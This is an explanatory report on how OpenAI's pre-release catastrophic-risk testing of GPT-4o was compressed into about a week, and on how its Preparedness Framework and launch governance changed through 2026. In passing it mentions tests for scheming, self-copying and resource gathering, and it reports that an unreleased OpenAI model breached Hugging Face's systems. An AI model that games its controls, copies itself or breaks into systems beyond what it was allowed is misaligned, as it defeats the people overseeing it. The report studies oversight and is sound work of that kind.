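# Shortened pre-release safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3

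## How does OpenAI test a model before release, and who sets the launch date?

Before OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, releases a new AI model, its own staff and outside specialists test whether the model could help someone cause catastrophic harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, into one week to meet a launch date already set. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to assess OpenAI's newest models, while earlier testers had months. One of those models was o3, which reasons through a problem in steps before it answers.

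Both reports concern the testing window, the time between testers getting a model (or a version close to it) and the model's public release. Whether a short window broke a promise depends on what OpenAI had promised. Its written rules, the Preparedness Framework, cover the dangers it tests for, the results that block a release, and who decides. A beta version applied when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and version 2 followed in April 2025, the day before o3's release.

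### Kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is the automated test set, a fixed list of questions or tasks that a computer gives to the model and grades. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the rules, includes the example of tests written by specialists that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, with questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Staff can rerun such a set on every new version of a model. The score is only a proxy, because a model that does well on written questions about laboratory work may not be useful to a beginner in a laboratory.

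Measuring how much a model helps people requires a trial with human participants, in which researchers compare what participants can do with and without the model. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk uses this comparison, because it depends on how much a novice gains over someone with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts laboratory studies of this kind among its "resource-intensive" evaluations, and extra computing power does little to speed up recruitment or lab work.

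Red teaming is a looser exercise in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI used GPT-4o as its example in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies describe their safety practices. It said that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months before launch. This is compatible with the single week reported by the Washington Post, which refers to the separate tests for catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework.

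External evaluators run their own tests before release. They include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and government institutes. They depend on OpenAI for access to the model, so OpenAI determines how long they can test it.

A model keeps changing until shortly before launch, so testers often work on a checkpoint, a saved version from some point in its training. Starting on an early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the released version may behave differently. Testers also have to do elicitation, which means using better prompts, added tools or extra training to get the model to show the most it can do. A poor score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody has yet found how to bring it out. OpenAI accepts this and treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound,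 rather than a ceiling" on what users may later get from the model.

The most demanding form of elicitation is the fine-tuned evaluation, in which staff give a copy of the model extra training in a dangerous task and then test it to estimate what a determined misuser could achieve. When the model launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes the safety tests and their results.

### The rules in force for GPT-4o

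OpenAI adopted the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The framework named four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning the ability to act, gather resources and improve AI systems without human direction. OpenAI would grade a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. The threshold for release was between medium and high.

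| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers markedly faster at key tasks, for example by halving the time needed | With tools, finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets someone with basic training create one |
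| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Carries out open-ended research tasks on real AI code that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

OpenAI described its estimates of these levels as speculative. Several of the levels also take considerable judgement to assess. It is hard to picture a test that would show whether a model equals a "country-wide change agent", and a team with only a week to test would presumably use something simpler.

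The preparedness team, which ran the tests, kept an up-to-date scorecard with two scores for each category. The pre-mitigation score measured how dangerous the model was without safety measures. For this score, OpenAI committed to testing both the base model with tailored prompts and copies fine-tuned for the particular misuse. The post-mitigation score came from the same tests with safety measures in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if the score was high or lower. If a model scored high before mitigation, OpenAI could still release it after adding enough safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted users, to bring the post-mitigation score down to medium.

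Nobody can test the safeguarded model until the safeguards exist, so at least some of the testing must happen late, however early the rest begins. If safety training overruns and the launch date stays fixed, less time remains for the post-mitigation tests.

The beta required evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) had more than doubled. The preparedness team also had to report monthly to its superiors. The beta did not say how long a test must last or set a minimum number of days between the end of training and release. Other companies' rules may have the same gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI companies' rules, identifies a commitment about when and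 how often to evaluate as the common element on timing. A company can meet that commitment with a test of any length.

### From test result to launch decision

Under the beta, the preparedness team ran the tests and wrote up the evidence for each case. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel drawn from across the company, judged how strong the evidence was and drafted next steps. The SAG's chair then forwarded the case to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, with copies to the board of directors and the preparedness team. Leadership made the final decision, which the board could review and, where necessary, reverse.

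The SAG's formal powers were thus advisory, and limited even for an advisory body. Leadership appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, and the chair settled disagreements within the group. OpenAI instructed the SAG to recommend measures that were as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, with a pause in deployment as the last resort. Leadership could also act without waiting for the SAG, which, according to the framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

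The document's real constraint on leadership was, on paper, the medium-or-below rule. But leadership also had to approve changes to the scorecard, so the people the rule restrained made the final decision on the grade that triggered it. OpenAI did provide for independent audits of the scorecard evaluations, and the board was to receive documentation without having to ask for it. The effectiveness of those checks would depend on whether an auditor or a director had time to act before a launch.

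OpenAI sets the launch date outside the safety process, which can only confirm or delay it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the release decision and therefore also has formal control over the date, subject to the board.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month GPT-4o launched. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so it had no power of its own to delay GPT-4o. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

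That changed on 16 September 2024, when OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave up his seat. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the power to delay in a progress report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The committee had four members by November 2025, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter that Fortune (2025) carried.

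The committee can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, which formally gives it more power than the SAG. Having this power doesn't show that the committee has ever used it. The committee is also removed from the testing and relies on reports to learn that a test was rushed, and those reports won't include problems that the test was too short to find.

### What changed the day before o3

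Version 2 took effect on 15 April 2025 and left the decision process largely unchanged. OpenAI wrote more plainly than before that leadership makes "deployment go/no-go decisions" and may accept any remaining risk, and it repeated the sentence about the filibuster. The Safety and Security Committee took over reviewing decisions and may also require reports from leadership, while the board kept the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. Employees may now ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, and may report suspected breaches of the policy.

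The rule on what OpenAI may release changed more. OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades, saying they had no practical role in the process, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it opens a new route. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The revised framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and no longer covers persuasion.

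The beta already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium. Version 2 changed how OpenAI shows that the safeguards work. Under the beta, staff reran the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which OpenAI later called a flawed approach. Under version 2, they assess each safeguard and write up the results in a Safeguards Report. This is arguably better science, because a model that refuses to answer a test question may still answer a cleverer one. It also replaces a score that had a fixed limit with the SAG's judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient, which leadership can overrule.

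The change in version 2 that matters most for the length of testing is the division of tests into "scalable evaluations", which are automated, and "deep dives", which include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments. Every model within the framework's scope must go through the scalable evaluations before release. OpenAI sets a cutoff for each one in advance, and if the model stays below it, the SAG may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. A deep dive follows if the SAG asks for one, and outside testing takes place when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and when it is "available and feasible". Because both are conditional, OpenAI can release a model under version 2 on automated results alone.

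In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests could keep up with the faster pace. It promised to continue deep dives to check that the automated tests measured the right things. This arrangement is reasonable if the deep dives are recent and cover models of similar ability. The automated tests are least certain to be valid for a model well ahead of its predecessors, which is also when their results matter most.

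Version 2 weakens one of the beta's commitments and drops another. The beta promised tests on fine-tuned copies as a general practice. Version 2 requires a model variant that seldom refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the underlying numbers that would let anyone retrain it. Version 2 also omits the trigger at a doubling of effective compute, and its change log does not list the removal. Both changes reduce the work OpenAI must do between finishing a model and launching it. Neither version sets a minimum number of days for that work.

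The clause that drew the most attention allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) described this as a provision about releasing a "critical risk" model after a rival had released a similar one, and reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts. The text is somewhat narrower, since OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The argument for the clause is that holding back achieves little once an equally dangerous system is on the market. The argument against it is that OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and would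 do so when commercial pressure to release was highest. The clause does not address the length of testing.

### Revisions since 2025

OpenAI promised in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework to review it at least once a year. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Like version 2, the new document provides for scalable evaluations before deployment but does not set their length. It refers back to version 2 for the details of who decides on a release. When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

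By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and while OpenAI suspected that another model, Astra, had reached a critical level of cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) both reported the rewrite. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the framework of April 2025.

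Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by then.

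## What happened in the weeks before GPT-4o's launch?

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on Monday, 13 May 2024, in a live webcast hosted by Mira Murati, its chief technology officer at the time. The model was the company's first big opportunity to apply its beta Preparedness Framework, which was less than five months old. When Altman announced the preparedness team in October 2023, he said it aimed to set "a new high-water mark for quantitative, evidence-based work". Most of what the public knows about the team's work on GPT-4o comes from people who talked to reporters anonymously.

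The Washington Post broke the story. It interviewed three people familiar with the matter, who withheld their names for fear of retaliation, and a representative of the preparedness team, who also withheld his name. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded for the company. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted the article in full. The Post's article had appeared by 12 July 2024, when the Washington Examiner published a short summary, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024).

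Fortune published a second detailed account on 1 October 2024, days after Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) drew on interviews with current and former employees and other people who knew the company's workings, all of whom asked for anonymity because they feared breaking non-disclosure agreements. The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of the same timeline in September, and Kahn and colleagues wrote that multiple sources had confirmed those parts to Fortune, without specifying which ones. A claim that they attribute to one source may therefore have more support than it appears to have.

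Anonymity also makes it hard to count witnesses. Fortune's sources may include some of the three people who spoke to the Post, in which case agreement between the two articles is weaker evidence than it looks.

### April: a tight date and a fallback plan

The preparedness representative told the Post he realised the testing schedule would be tight. In April he raised this with company leaders, including Murati, and they agreed on a "fallback plan". If the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

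If this is accurate, the leaders had a launch date in mind by April, before the preparedness team had the final model, and the team had tested at least one version of GPT-4o before the test week in May. The beta framework called for tests during and after training, so an earlier round would fit the rules. Earlier testing would also help explain why staff expected the final version to pass.

With a tested version in reserve, staff who found a problem a few days before the launch could report it without asking anyone to cancel the event, which they would know was expensive and embarrassing. Leaders could also act on the report without having to cancel.

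However, the plan could only work if the tests produced a clear warning before 13 May. A problem that testers had no time to find or confirm would not have triggered it. It is also unclear what counted as "anything alarming". The beta framework prohibited releasing a model that scored high after mitigation, but the phrase could mean that or something milder, and the Post did not report a more exact condition.

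If the two versions were very similar, the earlier tests were good evidence about the final version, but the earlier version might have had the same faults. If the final version was much more capable, the earlier tests were weaker evidence, and the leaders would have had more to lose by switching to the earlier one. The representative's account is the only evidence that the plan existed. He took part in the talks, so he was well placed to know, but he was also defending his own team's work.

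### Dry runs and party invitations

A few weeks before the launch, the preparedness team began rehearsing the tests in what the representative called "dry runs", so that it would have "all systems go the moment we have the model". The team scheduled human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model arrived, which he said cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. This has received less news coverage than the pressure on the testers. A panel that receives results shortly before a launch has little opportunity to ask for a second test.

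These preparations suggest that OpenAI had not forgotten about the tests until the last moment. The team knew weeks in advance that time would be short, so it could plan ahead and spend money to prepare. That early knowledge also makes the short window harder to excuse as an accident. Leaders had heard about the problem in April and kept the launch date. The testing window ran from the final model's arrival to the launch, so they could have lengthened it by freezing the model earlier or launching later. Neither the Post nor Fortune explained why the final model arrived when it did.

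OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the launch. According to the Post, it sent the invitations before testing of the model had begun. One of the three anonymous people said OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

The party is weak evidence about the tests themselves, though it became the best-known detail of the story. A company can plan an event and later cancel it. And if the representative is right about the fallback plan, OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, so it would have had something to celebrate either way. The invitations do suggest that the company treated the date as fixed, and they signalled to testers about to begin work which result everyone expected.

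The Post reported that employees also expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought. Their complaint was about the process and doesn't depend on GPT-4o having been dangerous. A team that rushes a test because everyone expects a pass may well be right about the model, but it is less likely to find out if it is wrong, which is much of the reason for testing. Rushing also sets a precedent for later models, which staff may have less reason to be confident about.

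### One week or nine days?

The Post reported that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and the preparedness representative confirmed that they took place within a week. One of Fortune's sources gave a slightly longer figure, saying that teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked 20 or more hours a day to meet the launch date. "It was definitely rushed," the source said. Another source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards" and said that everyone hated the process.

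On 24 October, Fortune (2024) repeated the nine-day figure and attributed it to "sources", in the plural. The magazine may have found a second source by then, or it may have been less careful with the attribution.

The two figures don't necessarily conflict. The Post's week covers the tests under the Preparedness Framework, while Fortune's source spoke of safety assessments more generally, which could include work by other teams. Both figures could also describe the same period, since a working week plus the weekends on either side is nine days. GPT-4o launched on a Monday, so that period would have run from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May. This is only a guess, because neither outlet gave a start date.

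It is also unclear whether the nine days included the Safety Advisory Group's review and the leaders' decision, and this matters more than the uncertainty about the two days. If they did, the testers had less than nine days. Otherwise, the review and decision had to fit into the time left before the webcast.

The source who described 20-hour days may have meant only the worst days. Nine such days come to 180 hours per person, more than a month of ordinary work, and few people could keep that up. Long hours make up for some of the lost calendar time, since testers can read more of the model's answers each day, but long hours are less useful for checking because tired people miss things.

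Neither figure includes the work of the outside red teamers. In OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company dated this work from early March to late June 2024 and divided it into four phases:

| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and candidates for release, with improved safety measures |
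| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, used through the voice mode of the iPhone app |

Some outside testers had a version of GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch. They looked for problems such as illegal content, misinformation, bias, breaches of privacy, impersonation and copyright violations. They also examined its abilities in the natural sciences, which bear on chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's list of the topics they covered did not include hacking or autonomous action, two of the four categories in the beta framework.

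In OpenAI's defence, Held told the Post that the company had "conducted extensive internal and external" tests to meet the voluntary safety commitments that it and more than a dozen other companies had made to the White House. The record of red teaming supports her statement, but the employees were complaining about the catastrophic-risk tests, which months of work on voices, bias and illegal content could not replace.

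### Did OpenAI finish the tests before the launch?

The representative and Fortune's source disagree more seriously about whether OpenAI finished the tests. The representative said that a week was enough to complete them, although he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]," he told the Post. Fortune reported that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing when GPT-4o launched, and that the safety team had made only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. This account appears to come from the same source who described the nine days.

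Both accounts could be partly right. A team can run every test on a model within a week and still need more time to check the grading, repeat unusual results and look for mistakes in the tests themselves. OpenAI's team may therefore have completed the tests, as the representative said, before anyone had finished verifying the results, as Fortune's source said. But the source also said that the testing was not entirely concluded. If the source meant the preparedness tests, that contradicts the representative's account, and no public document shows who is right.

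If it refers to safety testing as a whole, OpenAI's own dates support the source. The red teaming lasted until late June, about six weeks after the webcast, and OpenAI wrote in August that red teaming was still going on for the programming interface that developers use to access GPT-4o.

Safety work continued after the launch on 13 May, but that does not show that OpenAI released untested features. Although it kept the main launch date, the company was willing to delay part of the product for safety work. Held said it had initially held back some multimedia features to continue that work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* identified the delayed feature as voice, which OpenAI had moved to the autumn for further safety tests, and added that confusing communication had led many users to expect voice at launch. The final phase of red teaming used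 the voice mode, so at least some of the work after 13 May concerned a feature that the public did not yet have.

The dispute over completeness also affects the Safety Advisory Group's review. In the system card, published on 8 August, OpenAI stated that the group had reviewed the preparedness evaluations and safety measures as part of the process for safe deployment. This suggests the review took place before the launch, as the beta framework's procedure also implied. A review before the launch could only use the results available by then. If Fortune's source is right, those results were preliminary, and the group had already been told to expect little time to review them.

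OpenAI published the card almost three months after the launch and about four weeks after the Post's report. It rated GPT-4o low in three of the four categories and borderline medium for persuasion, all within the limit for release. According to Fortune's source, a researcher later challenged the persuasion rating. The scores don't show how much of the testing OpenAI had done by 13 May, because the August card may include work done after the launch.

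OpenAI defended its safety process to both outlets. Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and had determined that GPT-4o was safe to deploy. In the replies that the outlets printed, OpenAI did not say when the tests began and ended. Those dates would have answered much of the criticism if the testing had been longer than the reports claimed.

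### Did Google's conference set the date?

Google planned to open I/O, its annual conference for software developers, on 14 May, the day after OpenAI's webcast. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI knew that Google would announce many new AI features there and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. More than one source told them that OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from these announcements and prevent the impression that Google was pulling ahead.

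On the morning that I/O opened, Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'* that OpenAI might have managed to "steal some thunder" from Google the day before. Their article confirms the order of events but is not evidence of OpenAI's motive, since anyone might have drawn the same conclusion from the dates alone.

OpenAI denied the claim and told Fortune that only its own internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with the preparedness representative's account that he went to the company's leaders in April because the time for testing would be tight. Testing time would not have been tight if the release date had depended on completing the safety tests.

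A more charitable reading is that OpenAI set a provisional date and would have moved it if the model had not been ready. Many companies plan launches this way, and a safety process can still cancel a date chosen for publicity. Fortune's source said that safety staff asked for more time and leaders refused, which would count against this reading.

### Who refused more time?

According to Fortune's source, safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, and she told them the timing could not be changed. The source said Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at the request of safety teams, over the objections of the commercial side. This person is the only source for the exchange, and Fortune did not report whether the person heard it firsthand or learned of it from others. Murati's spokesperson disputed that stress or problems with management had led to her departure, but Fortune printed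 no reply from Murati about the request for more time.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, blames Altman instead. In 2026, he sued OpenAI and Altman over harms that he attributes to ChatGPT. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quoted the complaint as alleging that safety staff demanded more time and "Altman personally overruled them". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google's release and spent one week evaluating a model that required months of testing.

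The complaint's claims are allegations, and Fox Business did not report any witness, message or document that supports the one about Altman. Part of the complaint seems to come from the Post, since it mentions one week of testing and uses the preparedness representative's words, "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Florida's one-week figure is therefore probably not independent confirmation. The claim that Altman overruled the staff can't come from the Post's article, which attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders and did not report that Altman personally rejected a request. OpenAI's written rules did not require months of testing, because the beta framework set no minimum length. Florida may mean that a proper test would have taken months, which is a question for experts.

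The two versions are compatible. The research and technical teams reported to Murati, so they would naturally have taken a request to her. Altman, as chief executive, had the final say on a release unless he delegated it, so Murati may have passed on a decision he had already made. The reported answer, that the timing could not be changed, could have come from someone who did not control the date or from someone who did and wanted to end the discussion.

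Fortune's reporting on another model gives Florida's claim some indirect support. One source said that Altman pushed for the quick release of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024, and that the company overruled teams under Murati who thought it was not ready. This suggests that Altman was sometimes directly involved in setting launch dates, though it doesn't show that he was for GPT-4o.

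The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 was a chance to question some of these people under oath. Musk, who helped found the company, claimed it had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose. In recorded testimony played in court on 6 May, Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also testified that he had undermined her role as technology chief, although she had wanted him to remain chief executive during the crisis of November 2023.

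Murati testified that Altman had told her an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, as Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reported. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, added that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

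Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo was sworn, and she was directly involved, so it is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark to a reporter. It is relevant to how Altman treated safety reviews, and someone who believes Florida's allegation will see a pattern in it. But it concerns whether an earlier model needed a review at all, while the dispute over GPT-4o is about how much time was allowed for tests that did take place. The testimony does not establish who refused more time for those tests. Murati also had a personal stake in that question, since Fortune's source had named her as the person who refused.

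In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Big Technology noted that the trial largely dealt with OpenAI's earlier years. The case was about OpenAI's change from its original non-profit form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company rushed GPT-4o.

### What is admitted, corroborated or dependent on one source

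OpenAI's Held conceded on the record that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. The anonymous preparedness representative went further, confirming that the testing took a single week, calling the timing squeezed and saying "Let's not do it again." His admissions are more persuasive than his assurances that the work was sufficient, because he had an obvious reason to defend his team and little reason to invent flaws in its work.

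| Claim | Who supports it | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted** | | |
| The launch was stressful for staff | Held, on the record | Conceded |
| The catastrophic-risk tests took one week, and the timing was squeezed | The Post's reporting and the preparedness representative | Held denied cutting corners |
| **Corroborated** | | |
| Leaders set the date before the tests of the final model | The Post's three sources; the representative's account of April fits | Release dates follow only internal safety and readiness processes |
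| OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference | At least two of Fortune's sources; Florida alleges the same | Denied |
| **Dependent on one source, or nearly so** | | |
| Leaders agreed on a fallback plan | The representative | None reported |
| OpenAI sent the party invitations before testing began | The Post's reporting, with one person quoted on it | None reported |
| Teams had nine days and worked 20-hour days | One Fortune source; Fortune later cited "sources" for the nine days | A general objection to Fortune's account |
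| OpenAI had not fully concluded or verified the tests at launch | Apparently the same Fortune source | The representative had called the week sufficient |
| Murati refused more time | The same Fortune source | None specific to this claim |
| **Alleged in court** | | |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff | Florida's complaint | None reported |

There is less evidence about the test week than the number of articles suggests. The Washington Examiner and The Decoder both summarised the Post's report and added no witnesses of their own. Their headlines also described one week of catastrophic-risk tests as one week of "safety testing", which leaves out the months of red teaming.

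Some critics quoted in these articles were not describing the test week either. The Post's account of GPT-4o quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. But Saunders had resigned in February 2024, before the April talks, so he could not have seen what happened in May. His remark supports the view that OpenAI had rushed safety work before.

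## Did the short GPT-4o test let faults through?

OpenAI maintains that its short test of GPT-4o reached the right result, but two separate claims suggest otherwise. One of Fortune's anonymous sources said that a researcher later found the model might be too persuasive to release under OpenAI's own rules. Since August 2025, bereaved families, users and the state of Florida have also sued OpenAI over harm that they blame partly on the compressed testing.

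Neither claim concerns the other three categories in the beta Preparedness Framework, all of which OpenAI rated low. The published results support that rating for hacking and autonomy. OpenAI reported in its August 2024 system card that GPT-4o, given ten attempts at each hacking exercise, solved 19% of the exercises at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. GPT-4o also scored zero across 100 trials of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and gather resources.

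METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI launched its text version. METR found no significant gain over the earlier GPT-4 on tasks such as software engineering and hacking. Apollo Research thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming", which means gaming the controls on it to reach a goal. These results are so far below the "high" thresholds that a few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed the ratings.

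### What the persuasion test measured

The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion, which is near the line between low and medium and well below high. A model's overall score equals its highest category score, so GPT-4o's overall score was medium.

For text, OpenAI had GPT-4o write articles and chat with participants about selected political topics, then compared the change in participants' opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall, the model's articles and chats were no more persuasive than the human writing, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. This result only just counted as medium under the thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance.

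To test how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing a contested election. Participants heard a recorded clip or had a conversation, in each case with either an AI or a human voice, and OpenAI measured how much this changed their hypothetical party preference. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, the AI's effect was close to zero (0.8% for conversations and -0.72% for clips). OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low.

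A study that surveys people again after a week could hardly fit into seven to nine days of testing. OpenAI may have run the voice study on an earlier version of GPT-4o, or finished it after the May launch, when the public did not yet have the new voice mode. OpenAI wrote that it tested throughout training and did "a final sweep before model launch", but it didn't date the individual studies. The rating published in August may therefore be based on more evidence than the Safety Advisory Group had in May.

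The text study is better at detecting medium risk than high risk. Comparing a model's writing with professional articles shows roughly whether it matches typical human writing, which is the beta framework's threshold for medium. Even if a model won all twelve comparisons, OpenAI would not know whether it was slightly or far better than a newspaper columnist.

But GPT-4o was no more persuasive than professional writers overall, so it is unlikely to qualify as high. The published results therefore favour OpenAI. To overturn them, the later researcher would need to have found something the first study missed, such as prompts that made GPT-4o more persuasive or topics on which people changed their minds more easily.

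### The disputed "high" result

The source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told others at the company that its persuasion risk might be high. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the post-launch tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk, and it stood by the medium rating.

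OpenAI's reply confirms that someone obtained a higher rating after the launch, but OpenAI and the source disagree about whether that rating was correct. Fortune did not report what the flaw was or when the researcher got the result. The date matters because the system card, which OpenAI published 87 days after the launch to explain its ratings, does not discuss any higher persuasion rating. If the researcher had the result by then, OpenAI left out a relevant dispute.

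The delay also meant that nobody outside the company could examine the original studies for almost three months, while the public was already using the model.

If a high rating had been confirmed, OpenAI could still have released GPT-4o with enough safeguards. But the researcher's finding came after the launch, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether to restrict or withdraw a product already in use. It is also unclear which safeguards would have worked. A model can refuse to write political propaganda, but much of what makes it persuasive also makes it good at ordinary writing.

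OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its assessment because hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since if a model shifted many people's political opinions slightly, most would not notice and none would have an incident to report.

OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing the later tests, with their methods, sample sizes and thresholds, and explaining the flaw. Someone, preferably outside the company, could then correct the flaw and repeat the tests. OpenAI should also show that it checked the original studies equally carefully. If it looked for flaws only in unwelcome results, its ratings would end up too low, even if every flaw it found were real. Until OpenAI publishes the later tests, only the medium rating is supported by published evidence. The high rating rests on one anonymous account, which OpenAI has partly confirmed.

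### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The dispute has little practical importance for later models. OpenAI dropped persuasion from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so a high persuasion score no longer blocks a release.

The company said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many persuasion risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and its work on standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content. It said it would continue, outside the framework, to study its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being.

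The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that other teams and society at large could deal with medium persuasion risks, but he objected to applying that reasoning to the upper levels. The beta framework defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and he argued that society could not cope with that.

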